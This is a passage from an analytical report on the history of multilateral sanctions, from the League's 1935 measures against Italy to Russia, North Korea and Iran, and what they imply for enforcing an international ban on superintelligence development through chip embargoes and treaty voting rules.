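| I | 11 October | Stop selling arms to Italy and lift any arms embargo on Ethiopia |
| II | 14 October | Stop loans and credit to the Italian government, companies and individuals |
| III | 19 October | Stop importing Italian goods |
| IV | 19 October | Stop selling Italy certain materials, including rubber, tin, iron ore, aluminium and transport animals |
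| V | 19 October | Support one another against the resulting losses |

Proposal V was based on Article 16(3), in which members promised to support one another in applying economic and financial measures. Governments were to replace Italian imports with similar goods from countries taking part in the sanctions. If a country lost sales in Italy, the others were to be willing to negotiate buying more from it. They were also to consider reducing imports from League members that stayed out, to keep them from profiting. South Africa promised not to make new trade agreements with such members.

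More countries joined the sanctions than promised to share their cost. *Application of Sanctions*, a press report of 30 October 1935, counted 29 countries applying the import and export bans but only 12 that had accepted the proposal for mutual support. More than 40 had accepted it by the end of January 1936, but the proposal set no amounts and created no fund. A country that lost its Italian market was entitled to negotiate with its partners, who decided what to offer.

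By the same date, 52 governments had accepted the arms embargo. Paraguay accepted only that measure. Switzerland, which borders Italy, applied the financial and export measures but not the ban on Italian imports. Albania, Austria and Hungary applied none of the measures. *League of Nations Sanctions*, part of a series on Ethiopian history, describes them as either dependent on Italy or ideologically allied to its fascist government. The United States, Germany and Japan, three of the world's largest economies, were outside the League's sanctions.

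Even willing participants asked for exceptions. Time's *The League Sanctions* reported that Poland endorsed every measure but reserved the right to accept warships Italy was building for it. Another government wanted to keep importing spare parts for its electrical and textile industries. When the committee discussed banning coal exports, Yugoslavia asked to keep selling Italy 1,600 wagons a year of lignite, a low-grade coal that households near the border used for heating. The committee agreed because the amount was small.

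Spain complained that it was unfair to have to stop selling iron ore to Italy while other countries could still sell Italy the steel made from such ore. Its delegate said that the sacrifice was small but that he could not explain it to Spanish exporters. France's delegate replied that the ban still had some effect, because Italy would have to pay more for steel than for ore. He was probably right, but Spain was being asked to give up sales that would go to steelmakers elsewhere.

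### Why the League left out oil

Proposal IV covered camels and tin but not oil, coal or steel, because the committee had chosen goods whose supply League members largely controlled. On 2 November, Canada's delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding petroleum, coal, iron and steel once an embargo on them could be effective. Chile's delegate objected that non-members would trade more with Italy and "would receive a premium". Belgium's delegate warned that Italy would use the delay to build up stocks. The committee adopted the proposal four days later but set no date for it to take effect.

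On 2 December, Ernest Lapointe, Canada's acting foreign minister, said the proposal had been Riddell's personal opinion, not the government's. Canada was still willing to apply the sanctions the League had agreed on, but it did not want to be seen leading a push for harsher ones.

In February 1936, a committee of experts examined whether an oil embargo against Italy would work. Italy had used about 3.5 million tonnes of petroleum products in 1935 and had enough in stock for roughly two and a half to three months. Of the main exporting countries, only the United States was outside the League's sanctions. It had supplied 6.6% of Italy's petroleum between 1931 and 1934, but its exports had recently risen sharply, and it could easily have covered all of Italy's needs.

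The experts concluded that an embargo by all the sanctioning countries would become fully effective after about three to three and a half months if the United States limited its sales to their pre-1935 level. If American companies were free to sell more, the embargo would only make oil harder to get and more expensive. For the embargo to succeed, the United States therefore had to give up only the extra sales that the embargo would create, and could keep its normal trade.

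According to Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, American neutrality law did not allow President Roosevelt to embargo oil, and American shipments to Italy rose fivefold. Strang calls this sanctions-busting, but the League never banned oil, so the sales did not replace an embargoed supply. They did show how easily American companies could have replaced the lost supply if the League had banned oil.

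Strang also emphasises the fear that an oil embargo might provoke Italy into attacking League members. Britain had the strongest navy among them and would have done much of the fighting. France wanted to preserve its informal military alliance with Italy, which both countries saw as useful against Germany. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, proposed oil sanctions again on 2 March 1936, but opposition within the British and French cabinets blocked them, according to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*. Five days later, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the demilitarised part of Germany bordering France, making Italy's friendship look even more valuable.

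Hitler's interpreter later wrote that Mussolini had told Hitler an oil embargo would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia "within a week". The experts' estimate of Italian stocks makes this hard to believe, and Mussolini may have been exaggerating how narrowly he escaped. Ristuccia's economic model suggests that the effect of an oil embargo would have depended entirely on American policy. He also finds that Italian industry could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying coal.

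### How the sanctions ended

The sanctions that did take effect, on 18 November 1935, were meant to work slowly. Strang estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have taken about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency. Baer (1973) notes in *Sanctions and Security* that League members thought they had a fair chance of pushing Italy into a negotiated settlement, but that Ethiopia collapsed sooner than they expected. Italian troops entered the capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the sanctions began.

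Britain and France had meanwhile weakened their own threat by proposing, in December 1935, a settlement that would have given Italy a large part of Ethiopia. Public outrage in Britain forced the foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, to resign, but Mussolini had learned that the two leading enforcers wanted to avoid a confrontation. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships throughout the war.

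The League decided on 4 July 1936 to end the sanctions, and its members lifted them on 15 July, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. Britain recognised the annexation of Ethiopia in 1938. A British Foreign Office review, cited in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, suggested that collective security would not work as long as national interests outweighed the ideal of international order.

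Speed would matter even more under an AI ban. Italy's conquest of Ethiopia could be reversed, and was in 1941, but sanctions that took a year to work would not stop an ASI project that could finish in six months.

### How much there is to gain by staying out

An example illustrates the Chilean delegate's "premium." Suppose ten countries each sell a violator 10 shipments of chips a year at a profit of $1 million per shipment, so each earns $10 million. Six of them then join an embargo. If the other four can supply everything the violator wants, each sells 25 shipments. If the violator also pays them an extra $500,000 per shipment, each earns $37.5 million. If three of these four then join the embargo, the last country sells all 100 shipments and earns at least $150 million.

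In the models in earlier sections, the cost of enforcement, c, was fixed. Here it rises from $10 million for the first country to join to $150 million for the last. A country that valued stopping the violator at $100 million would join at a cost of $10 million or $37.5 million, but not $150 million. Chip denial could therefore fail even if every supplier wanted it to succeed, because the supplier whose refusal to join would defeat it also has the strongest incentive to refuse.

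Actual profits are usually smaller, because suppliers have limited capacity and compete with one another. As traders began to expect an oil embargo, the Italian price index for oil products rose by about 41% between June and November 1935. Ristuccia argues that this premium would have disappeared once enough American companies had started selling to Italy. He suspects that prices stayed high afterwards partly because the Italian government had created a monopoly on oil imports and wanted to reduce consumption. Competition among suppliers in states that stay out of sanctions limits what each earns, but it also lets the target buy supplies more cheaply.

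Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) studies US sanctions since 1950 and distinguishes countries that trade with a target for profit from those that give it aid for political reasons. Dubai made money by re-exporting goods to Iran. The Soviet Union and later Venezuela subsidised Cuba, which was expensive, and few countries copied them. Early found that both kinds of support made sanctions more likely to fail.

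Many of the countries that profited were American allies, including the United Arab Emirates, which Dubai is part of. Early argues that allies have more freedom to trade with sanctioned countries because Washington doesn't want to damage an alliance by punishing them. If this is right, members of an AI coalition could not assume that their closest partners would enforce the ban most reliably.

### Whether more senders make sanctions work better

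Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether sanctions work better when more countries join. Much of the early work used a collection of cases by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. About a third of the cases succeeded, and the successes tended to involve less international cooperation than the failures.

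Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines 99 cases of sanctions from 1945 to 1989 to explain when other countries join them. They were more likely to join when the leading country accepted substantial costs and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. Accepting costs made the leading country's commitment credible, and the institution's call made dropping out more embarrassing. Martin was explaining cooperation, and more cooperation does not necessarily make sanctions more successful.

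Daniel Drezner (2000) tested why cooperation on sanctions seemed to backfire and found that the problem was backsliding. Coalitions often started strong and then fell apart unless an international organisation supported them. Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan (2002) suggested a different reason, which is that the states imposing sanctions often want different things. If one wants a dictator to hold elections and another wants him to close a military base, he can satisfy one and break up the coalition. They expected multilateral sanctions to do better when the dispute concerned a single issue, as it would under an AI ban.

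Navin Bapat and Morgan (2009) repeated the comparison with a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, which covers 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. They found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. The dataset includes threats that senders never had to carry out, which matters because a target that expects to suffer may give in before sanctions start. This result is more plausible than the earlier one, but it does not prove that recruiting another sender would help in any particular case.

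Countries choose when to seek partners for sanctions. If they do so mainly in hard disputes, partners can appear harmful even when they help. In a hypothetical set of 100 easy disputes and 100 hard ones, suppose sanctions by one country succeed 50% of the time in easy disputes and 10% in hard ones, while joint sanctions succeed 60% and 20% of the time. If countries act alone in 80 of the easy disputes and 20 of the hard ones, and jointly in the rest, unilateral sanctions will succeed 42% of the time and joint sanctions only 28%, even though partners improve the odds by ten percentage points in every dispute. Researchers try to adjust for difficulty, but they can't measure all of it.

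Newer research uses larger datasets and often measures economic damage instead of political success. The fourth release of the Global Sanctions Database covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. In research using this database, complete trade bans greatly reduced trade between the sanctioning and sanctioned states, while partial restrictions reduced it much less. These results do not show how much of the lost trade the sanctioned states replaced by trading with other countries.

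Sonali Chowdhry and colleagues (2024) used a model of world trade to address that question. They estimated that if China had joined the coalition, the economic loss would have been 79% larger from the 2012 sanctions on Iran and 22% larger from the 2014 sanctions on Russia. The loss therefore depends heavily on which country is missing, and a simple count of the countries imposing sanctions does not capture this.

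### Russia since 2022

In March 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but fewer than 50 imposed sanctions. The evidence was not in doubt, since Russian troops were openly advancing on Kyiv. Russia could veto any action by the Security Council, so the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies and the European Union led the sanctions. According to the journal CEJISS (2026), this is part of a broader shift in which the G7 and the EU have taken over much of the Council's role in designing sanctions.

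Sanctioned goods soon began to reach Russia through third countries. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after the invasion, especially exports of sanctioned goods. The increase was large for these small economies but replaced only a small part of Russia's lost imports.

China replaced far more, as its trade with Russia grew from $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024, before falling to about $228 billion in 2025. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised their prices to Russia for goods under Western export controls by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Russia could still get most of what it needed, though at higher prices.

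For oil, the coalition tried to use the self-interest of the countries that stayed out of the sanctions. The EU banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude in December 2022, but the G7 feared that removing Russian oil from the world market would raise prices for everyone. It therefore allowed its shipping and insurance companies to handle Russian oil bound for other countries only if the oil sold for no more than $60 a barrel. India could keep buying without joining the sanctions, and only had to bargain for a low price, which it wanted to do anyway.

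India bought less than 2% of its crude oil from Russia before the war and more than a third by 2024. According to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a Finnish research organisation, China bought about 47% of Russia's crude exports between December 2022 and late 2025, and India about 38%. In early 2023, Russian crude sold for roughly $30 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. The discount then shrank as Russia built up a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers that did not use Western insurance and so could ignore the price cap.

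The EU and Britain lowered their cap on the price of Russian oil to $47.60 a barrel in September 2025. The EU, which needs unanimity to change its sanctions, had also agreed on a formula for further adjustments, which brought the cap down to $44.10 in February 2026. The United States kept its own cap at $60. Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by 24% in 2025, to about 8.5 trillion roubles, but lower world oil prices and a stronger rouble explain much of the fall. American sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil, announced in October 2025, also made some buyers more cautious, because banks and refiners feared being penalised themselves.

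Sanctions have thus worked partly as a tax on Russia, and the states that stayed out collect some of it. Such a tax can make a long war harder to sustain, because Russia has to buy components and sell oil every month. It would be much less effective against a government that needed to make only one large purchase.

### What could be rerouted to an AI violator

Chips are the clearest example of why raising prices would not be enough to enforce a ban. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost a violator about $3.1 billion. With the 87% markup that Russia paid for controlled goods, they would cost about $5.8 billion. The difference would hardly deter a government that expected ASI to give it a decisive advantage. An embargo would have to prevent that government from getting enough chips at any price.

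Chips also last for years, whereas Italy would have burned through its oil in a few months, so the Belgian delegate's warning about stockpiling applies with more force to chips. If a coalition announced that it would cut off chips once enough suppliers had joined, the violator could buy what it needed in the meantime. It would not be enough for an abstaining country to keep its sales at their usual level, as the League's experts wanted the United States to do with oil, because a few months of normal sales by a large supplier might provide enough chips for a dangerous project. The coalition would need to control existing chips as well as new ones, including those that smugglers could buy second-hand.

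A violator can also rent computing power in a third country without importing chips. It might avoid detection by using a foreign subsidiary or spreading the work over several providers. But a cloud provider has a good chance of noticing a training run that occupies thousands of chips, and it can end a customer's access within minutes, which a chip seller usually cannot do. Cloud access is therefore easier to cut off than hardware if the host government requires its companies to check their customers. A country outside the ban could instead advertise that its providers do not check customers.

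Researchers are harder to control because they can carry what they know across a border. A ban would put some of them out of work in member countries, making them easier for a violator to recruit. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan faced a similar problem with its weapons scientists. In 1992, they agreed with Russia to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid these scientists to do civilian research so they would not sell their skills abroad. An AI coalition could do something similar, but it would have to compete with much higher salaries than Soviet physicists earned.

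## Who decides to punish, and who can block the decision

Russia could veto UN sanctions against itself, so countries that kept trading with it after 2022 broke no UN rule. When the Security Council does order sanctions, every UN member is legally required to apply them. But the order comes after a series of decisions. Some of these need only a majority, but a single state can block others.

### From a finding to a penalty

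The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no enforcement body of its own. It relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board of 35 countries judges whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, an Executive Council of 41 countries and a conference of all members. Both treaties depend on the Security Council for sanctions that bind every state.

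| Stage | Nuclear treaty | Chemical weapons treaty | Who can stop it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors visit under an agreement with the country | A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it | The accused, by shutting inspectors out |
| Finding | IAEA board, by majority | Executive Council, by two thirds | Nobody |
| Penalty within the treaty | The board can cut off technical aid | The conference can suspend a member's rights, by two thirds | Nobody |
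| Referral to the UN | IAEA board, by majority | Executive Council or conference, by two thirds | Nobody |
| Binding sanctions | Security Council, with nine of 15 votes | The same | Any of the five permanent members |
| Supervising the sanctions | A committee of all 15 Council members, by consensus | The same | Any Council member |
| Applying them | Each government | Each government | Each government, for its own trade |

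Russia and China could not stop the IAEA board from reporting Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. The board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and only Niger voted with them, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The majority had found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 but then put off the report three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report a breach but sets no deadline. The case took fifteen months to reach the Council, whereas in 2006 Iran was already under UN sanctions fifteen months after the board's finding.

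A referral doesn't oblige the UN Security Council to act. The IAEA board reported North Korea in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expects no action on the new Iranian referral either, because Russia and China joined Iran in a statement condemning it.

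Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were able to punish Syria without the Security Council, but only mildly. In 2020, investigators from the organisation that administers the convention concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah. The organisation's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. When Syria failed to do so, the conference of member states suspended its voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15. Under Article XII, the conference can also recommend sanctions, a power that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attributes to the Executive Council. But only the Security Council could have made sanctions compulsory, and Russia and China had vetoed them in February 2017.

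### North Korea's sanctions lose their monitors

Between 2006 and 2017, the Security Council passed ten resolutions imposing or tightening sanctions on North Korea, and Russia and China voted for all of them. These sanctions have no end date. Russia now opposes them in practice but cannot cancel them, because that would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

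The panel of experts that investigated violations was easier to remove than the sanctions, because the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. A veto can only stop the Council from acting, so this one ended the panel's monitoring but left in place the sanctions, which did not need renewal.

In October 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries created a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The team has published three reports:

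- In May 2025, it reported that North Korea had sent arms and troops to Russia and received fuel and weapons in return, in breach of UN sanctions (Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine* summarises the findings).
- In October 2025, it reported that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US government later put the total for 2025 above $2 billion.
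- In September 2026, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimated that North Korean workers abroad had earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025.

The last report concerns a 2017 Council rule that forbade UN members to let North Koreans earn money on their territory and gave members until 2019 to send existing workers home. MSMT estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still working in at least 17 countries. It puts 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, so almost all of them work in two permanent members that voted for the ban. Russia gives some of them student visas to hide that they are workers.

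The UN paid for the old panel from its regular budget, to which all members contribute, including Russia and China. Because of the veto, the 11 governments now do the work voluntarily and at their own expense. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some Council members feel that the team carries less weight than a body appointed by the Council. Since the team consists of the United States and its partners, a government that doesn't want to act can easily call its findings biased.

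The reports have still had some effect. In October 2026, the 11 countries and the EU jointly welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean hacking and overseas labour, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But these sanctions came from governments that already wanted to enforce the rules.

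### How the snapback reversed the veto

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. If Iran later cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed new ones. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, avoided this with a snapback, a rule by which lifted sanctions return automatically unless a vote prevents it. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes the procedure:

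1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that another is seriously failing to meet its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return.

Any permanent member can veto the resolution in the second step, so a single permanent member that wants the sanctions back can restore them even if the other 14 Council members disagree. Suppose each of the five permanent members has an independent 50% chance of favouring sanctions and will use its veto to get its way. Under the normal rule, all five have to favour sanctions, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Under the snapback, only one has to, which has a probability of about 97%. Real governments don't decide independently, but the example shows how much can depend on what happens if no resolution passes. The risk of the snapback is that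 it makes an unjustified penalty as easy to impose as a justified one.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required resolution, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, according to Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran*. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. A Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deadline by six months failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

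The United States had tried to use the snapback in 2020 and failed. It had left the deal in 2018, and the other participants argued that it had therefore lost the right to use the procedure. The UN secretary-general declined to proceed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The rule was the same in 2025, but this time the Council's president and UN officials accepted that the states invoking it had the right to do so.

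Russia and China rejected this in a letter with Iran, arguing that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They also said that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions had ended with it. The snapback was designed to work without consensus, but China's representative still objected in June 2026, telling the Council that its members had never reached a consensus on the Europeans' right to act, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026).

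Russia and China could no longer veto the sanctions, but they could still obstruct the committee that supervises them. The committee appoints its panel of experts by consensus, and The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries rejected all eight candidates. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although the panel had never started work. The dispute also left the North Korea sanctions committee without a chair, because Council members could not agree on who should chair their committees.

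Resolution 2231 let any permanent member of the Security Council use its veto to restore sanctions on Iran, but a veto could still block the monitoring of those sanctions. An AI agreement could avoid this gap by giving its monitors a permanent mandate and letting an official outside the council appoint them.

### Who has applied the restored sanctions

The EU brought back its earlier sanctions on Iran, and Britain announced a new programme. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, in *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025), expected little practical effect on international business. The United States added 44 people and organisations to its own sanctions list on 1 October 2025, which NE Global's *UN sanctions reimposed on Iran after commitments breached* describes as support for the snapback. Japan, Turkey and New Zealand also reimposed measures. Without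 a working committee or a panel of experts, it is hard to tell how many other governments have done the same, or how strictly.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the return of sanctions on Iran was unlawful and "cannot be implemented". The United States has since accused Russia of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, which the restored sanctions would forbid. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States also wants an independent panel of willing states to monitor the sanctions, which would again leave monitoring to volunteers.

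The snapback therefore restored a legal duty that two of the most important states refused to carry out. The duty still had some effect on other countries. New Zealand has no general law that lets it impose sanctions on its own, so it needed the UN decision to act. Other governments find it easier to ask their companies to give up business when the Security Council requires it. A voting rule can bring in countries that are willing to act but want legal authority, though they may add little pressure if the violator's main partners don't take part.

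### What one vote is worth in the European Union

The EU's sanctions on Russia work the opposite way from the snapback. Most of the economic restrictions expire after six months unless all 27 governments agree to extend them. Twice a year, therefore, a member that accepted the sanctions in 2022 can threaten to end them.

Hungary has used this power repeatedly. In January 2025, it held up the renewal until the European Commission issued a statement on the security of its energy supplies. That March, when the separate list of more than 2,400 sanctioned people and organisations was due for renewal, Hungary objected to several names, and the EU dropped four people. Hungary had won a larger concession in June 2022, when the EU banned Russian crude but exempted oil delivered by pipeline.

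A member can demand much more for its vote than the sanctions cost it. Suppose 26 governments each value another six months of sanctions at €100 million, while the 27th would lose €50 million. A payment of €50 million would cover its loss, but it could in theory demand almost €2.6 billion, the total the others would lose if it refused. Hungary settled for far less, presumably because it wanted EU money and cooperation on other matters. A state that depended less on its partners could demand more.

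In December 2025, the EU used an emergency economic power to freeze about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets indefinitely, which took its most valuable measure out of the renewal cycle. The decision needed only a qualified majority (at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU population), so Hungary and Slovakia could not block it.

Unanimity does have an advantage when governments must carry out the decision themselves, because each of them has agreed to it. Hungary bargained over the sanctions it was applying, but it had agreed to them. Russia and China had agreed to the snapback procedure in 2015 but opposed its use ten years later, and they ignored the result. A rule that makes it easier to order a penalty over a major power's objection also makes that power more likely to refuse to take part.

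### A council that begins with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues argue that starting the MIRI draft's Executive Council with only the United States and China reflects who has power over AI, and that a small membership makes the agreement easier to change quickly. They expect other influential states to join the Council later.

If a third country broke the ban, the United States and China could act quickly as long as they agreed. But either government could block the finding, or demand something in return for supporting it, if the violator was its ally. China might offer its vote in exchange for looser American chip controls, for instance, which could make the ban harder to enforce. Hungary bargained in a similar way when it used the renewals of EU sanctions on Russia to protect its energy supplies.

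The council could not act in the most dangerous case, a violation by China or the United States, because the accused would have half the votes. The draft permits the other country to use force or sabotage without a ruling, but a government deciding whether to support it would have only one superpower's accusation and the other's denial. The council also could not rule against the attacker afterwards, because the attacker could veto that ruling too.

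Excluding the accused from the vote would not help much in a council of only the United States and China. If China were accused, the United States would be the sole judge, and its ruling would be no more persuasive than its accusation. Exclusion works better in a larger body. In October 1935, the League of Nations Council did not count Italy's vote when the other members found that Italy had gone to war illegally.

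Even in a larger council, the accused may need only one ally if the other members must be unanimous. The EU can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously breaches its basic values. The accused has no vote, but all the other members must agree that there is a breach, and for several years Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other.

Majority voting, which the website version of MIRI's draft uses for most questions, avoids this problem. But the United States and China may refuse to join if other countries could outvote them. The great powers insisted on a veto when they founded the UN, and getting both AI powers to sign may likewise require one.

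Automatic penalties could limit that veto. Suppose the agreement's technical body reported an unauthorised training run in China, and a fixed set of penalties took effect after ten days unless the council cancelled them. China could not cancel them alone, because the United States would also have to agree. Other members would know which penalties to apply without waiting for a ruling.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. MIRI's draft instead requires council approval for such inspections, so adopting the Convention's rule would give the accused one fewer opportunity to obstruct. A member must still request an inspection, though, and none has done so since the Convention took effect in 1997.

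Automatic penalties could also remain on an innocent state. If the technical body had misread the evidence, the United States could keep the penalties in place by refusing to cancel them. The agreement would therefore need to let the technical body end them by withdrawing its report. It would also have to state precisely who could trigger the penalties and on what evidence, since a powerful violator would probably dispute whether they had been validly triggered, as Russia and China did over Iran.

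Even with a valid trigger, an automatic embargo would depend on dozens of governments stopping their own trade. Penalties that take effect when a permission expires would be easier to apply. For example, AI chips could be made to work only while several countries keep renewing their approval, an option that Scher and colleagues describe but leave out of their draft. Any one of those countries could then stop a violator's chips by not renewing its approval. Neither superpower could veto the shutdown, but each would have to give the other countries this power over its chips before anyone had broken the ban.

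## Sharing and compensating the costs

When a council orders an embargo, it costs some members more than others. A country that supplies most of what a violator needs may lose more by joining than it gains, while other members gain more than enough to cover its loss. Those members could offer it a side payment, the economists' term for a transfer that persuades a reluctant party to accept an agreement.

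### Paying a reluctant state to join

Suppose the United States, Japan and the Netherlands can stop a violator by refusing to sell it chipmaking machines, but only if all three refuse. The amounts below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| | Gain from stopping the violator | Cost of the embargo | Result without payments | Payment | Result with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 20 | +30 | pays 20 | +10 |
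| Japan | 30 | 15 | +15 | pays 5 | +10 |
| Netherlands | 10 | 25 | −15 | receives 25 | +10 |

Together the three countries gain 90 and lose 60, but without a payment the Netherlands would keep selling and the embargo would fail. The Dutch should accept any payment above 15, and the other two could pay up to 45 between them before they would rather abandon the embargo. The table splits the surplus of 30 equally, though the Dutch could hold out for more, as Hungary did over EU sanctions.

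The United States and Japan both benefit from Dutch participation, whoever pays for it, so each would like the other to pay. Japan can free-ride because the United States would rather pay the minimum of 15 alone, which leaves it with 15, than let the embargo fail. Without a country that gains enough to pay alone, the Dutch might get nothing. If the United States and Japan were replaced by nine countries that each stood to gain 5, at least four would have to share the payment for all of them to gain, and each country would prefer to be one of the five that didn't pay. Participants in the experiments on sanctioning funds behaved similarly when the rules did not fine non-payers.

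More countries can share the cost of an embargo than can take part in it. Uruguay has no chipmaking machines to withhold, but it could help compensate the Netherlands for lost sales. Withholding machines is a weakest-link good, since one supplier that keeps selling can undermine the embargo, whereas a compensation fund is a summation good that depends on the total paid in. The fund solves the problem of the unwilling supplier but leaves more room for free-riding among the payers.

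The payers also have to trust the Dutch estimate of the loss, which the Dutch have a reason to exaggerate. If they agree to pay after Dutch firms have lost their contracts, they can break their promise, but if they pay first, the Dutch can take the money and resume sales. Paying in instalments for as long as the embargo lasts would limit what either side could lose.

### Compensation for the embargo on Iraq

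Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a state with "special economic problems" caused by Security Council measures has the right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to compensation. Article 49 requires members to assist one another in carrying out the measures but, like Article 16(3) of the League Covenant, sets no amounts.

The Council first helped states in this position during its sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In 1973 it sent a mission with six experts to work out what neighbouring Zambia needed to reroute its trade. Donors covered that year's capital costs in full, but UN bodies later complained that aid to Zambia was insufficient, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General prepared pursuant to the note by the President* (1993).

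The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Twenty-one states then applied for help under Article 50 of the UN Charter and put their combined losses at more than $30 billion. A working group heard their cases, and the Council's sanctions committee appealed to other governments and international lenders for help. In March 1991, the 21 states jointly complained that the response did not match their needs.

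Most of the money went through a separate body, the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group. A British minister told the UK Parliament in a written answer (1991) that the US Treasury staffed and chaired the group and that it had no connection with the UN. Donors had by then pledged $13.4 billion, with $8.8 billion from the Gulf states, $2 billion from Japan and $2.6 billion from others. The group concentrated on the "front-line" states of Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. Egypt and Turkey had not applied under Article 50.

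ODI's *The Impact of the Gulf Crisis on Developing Countries* (1991), a briefing by a British research institute, estimated that the crisis cost Turkey $3.36 billion (4.9% of its national income), Jordan $1.77 billion (31.5%) and Egypt $985 million (2.9%). Egypt and Turkey together were expected to receive about $10 billion in aid, more than twice their combined losses, but Jordan only about $1 billion. Jordan had stayed neutral, and the Gulf states reportedly refused to give it anything. Yemen, also neutral, lost about a tenth of its national income and was not among the countries named for aid. The United States planned to cut its development aid to Yemen by more than 80%.

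These payments bought support for the American-led coalition at least as much as they compensated for the embargo. Egypt was also rewarded with debt relief. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wrote off $6.6 billion, although MERIP's *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991) notes that Egypt would never have repaid some of this. The United States forgave another $7 billion. Jordan did better than ODI expected. By the United Nations' count, it received about $1.3 billion from the group between 1990 and 1992, and creditors gave it $1.2 billion in debt relief in 1992.

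Donors were slow to pay. By October 1991 they had provided $10.6 billion of the $16.2 billion they had pledged, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office. The UN secretary-general later gave lower figures, $8.3 billion out of $15.7 billion. Part of the aid was project loans, which normally take time to spend, so the gap doesn't prove that donors broke their promises.

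The losses were also hard to measure. Egypt's government claimed about ten times as much as ODI estimated, partly by counting nearly $5 billion for new jobs. But Jordan's early estimate, $1.56 billion according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), was slightly below ODI's. ODI's figures include losses from higher oil prices and migrant workers' lost wages, some of which the crisis would have caused without an embargo. The UN secretary-general recommended concentrating on losses that followed directly from sanctions. For exports, this meant counting only goods that a country couldn't easily sell elsewhere and subtracting the cost of the imported materials it no longer had to buy.

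Governments were still arguing over who should bear the costs of sanctions in October 1999, when Jordan's representative told a UN committee that it was unfair to expect a target's neighbours and trading partners to bear them all (United Nations, 1999). Donors can use a fund they control to bring in the states they most need, but countries like Jordan can't rely on it for compensation. An AI coalition might accept that drawback if it needed only a few chip suppliers.

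### How allies paid for the Gulf War

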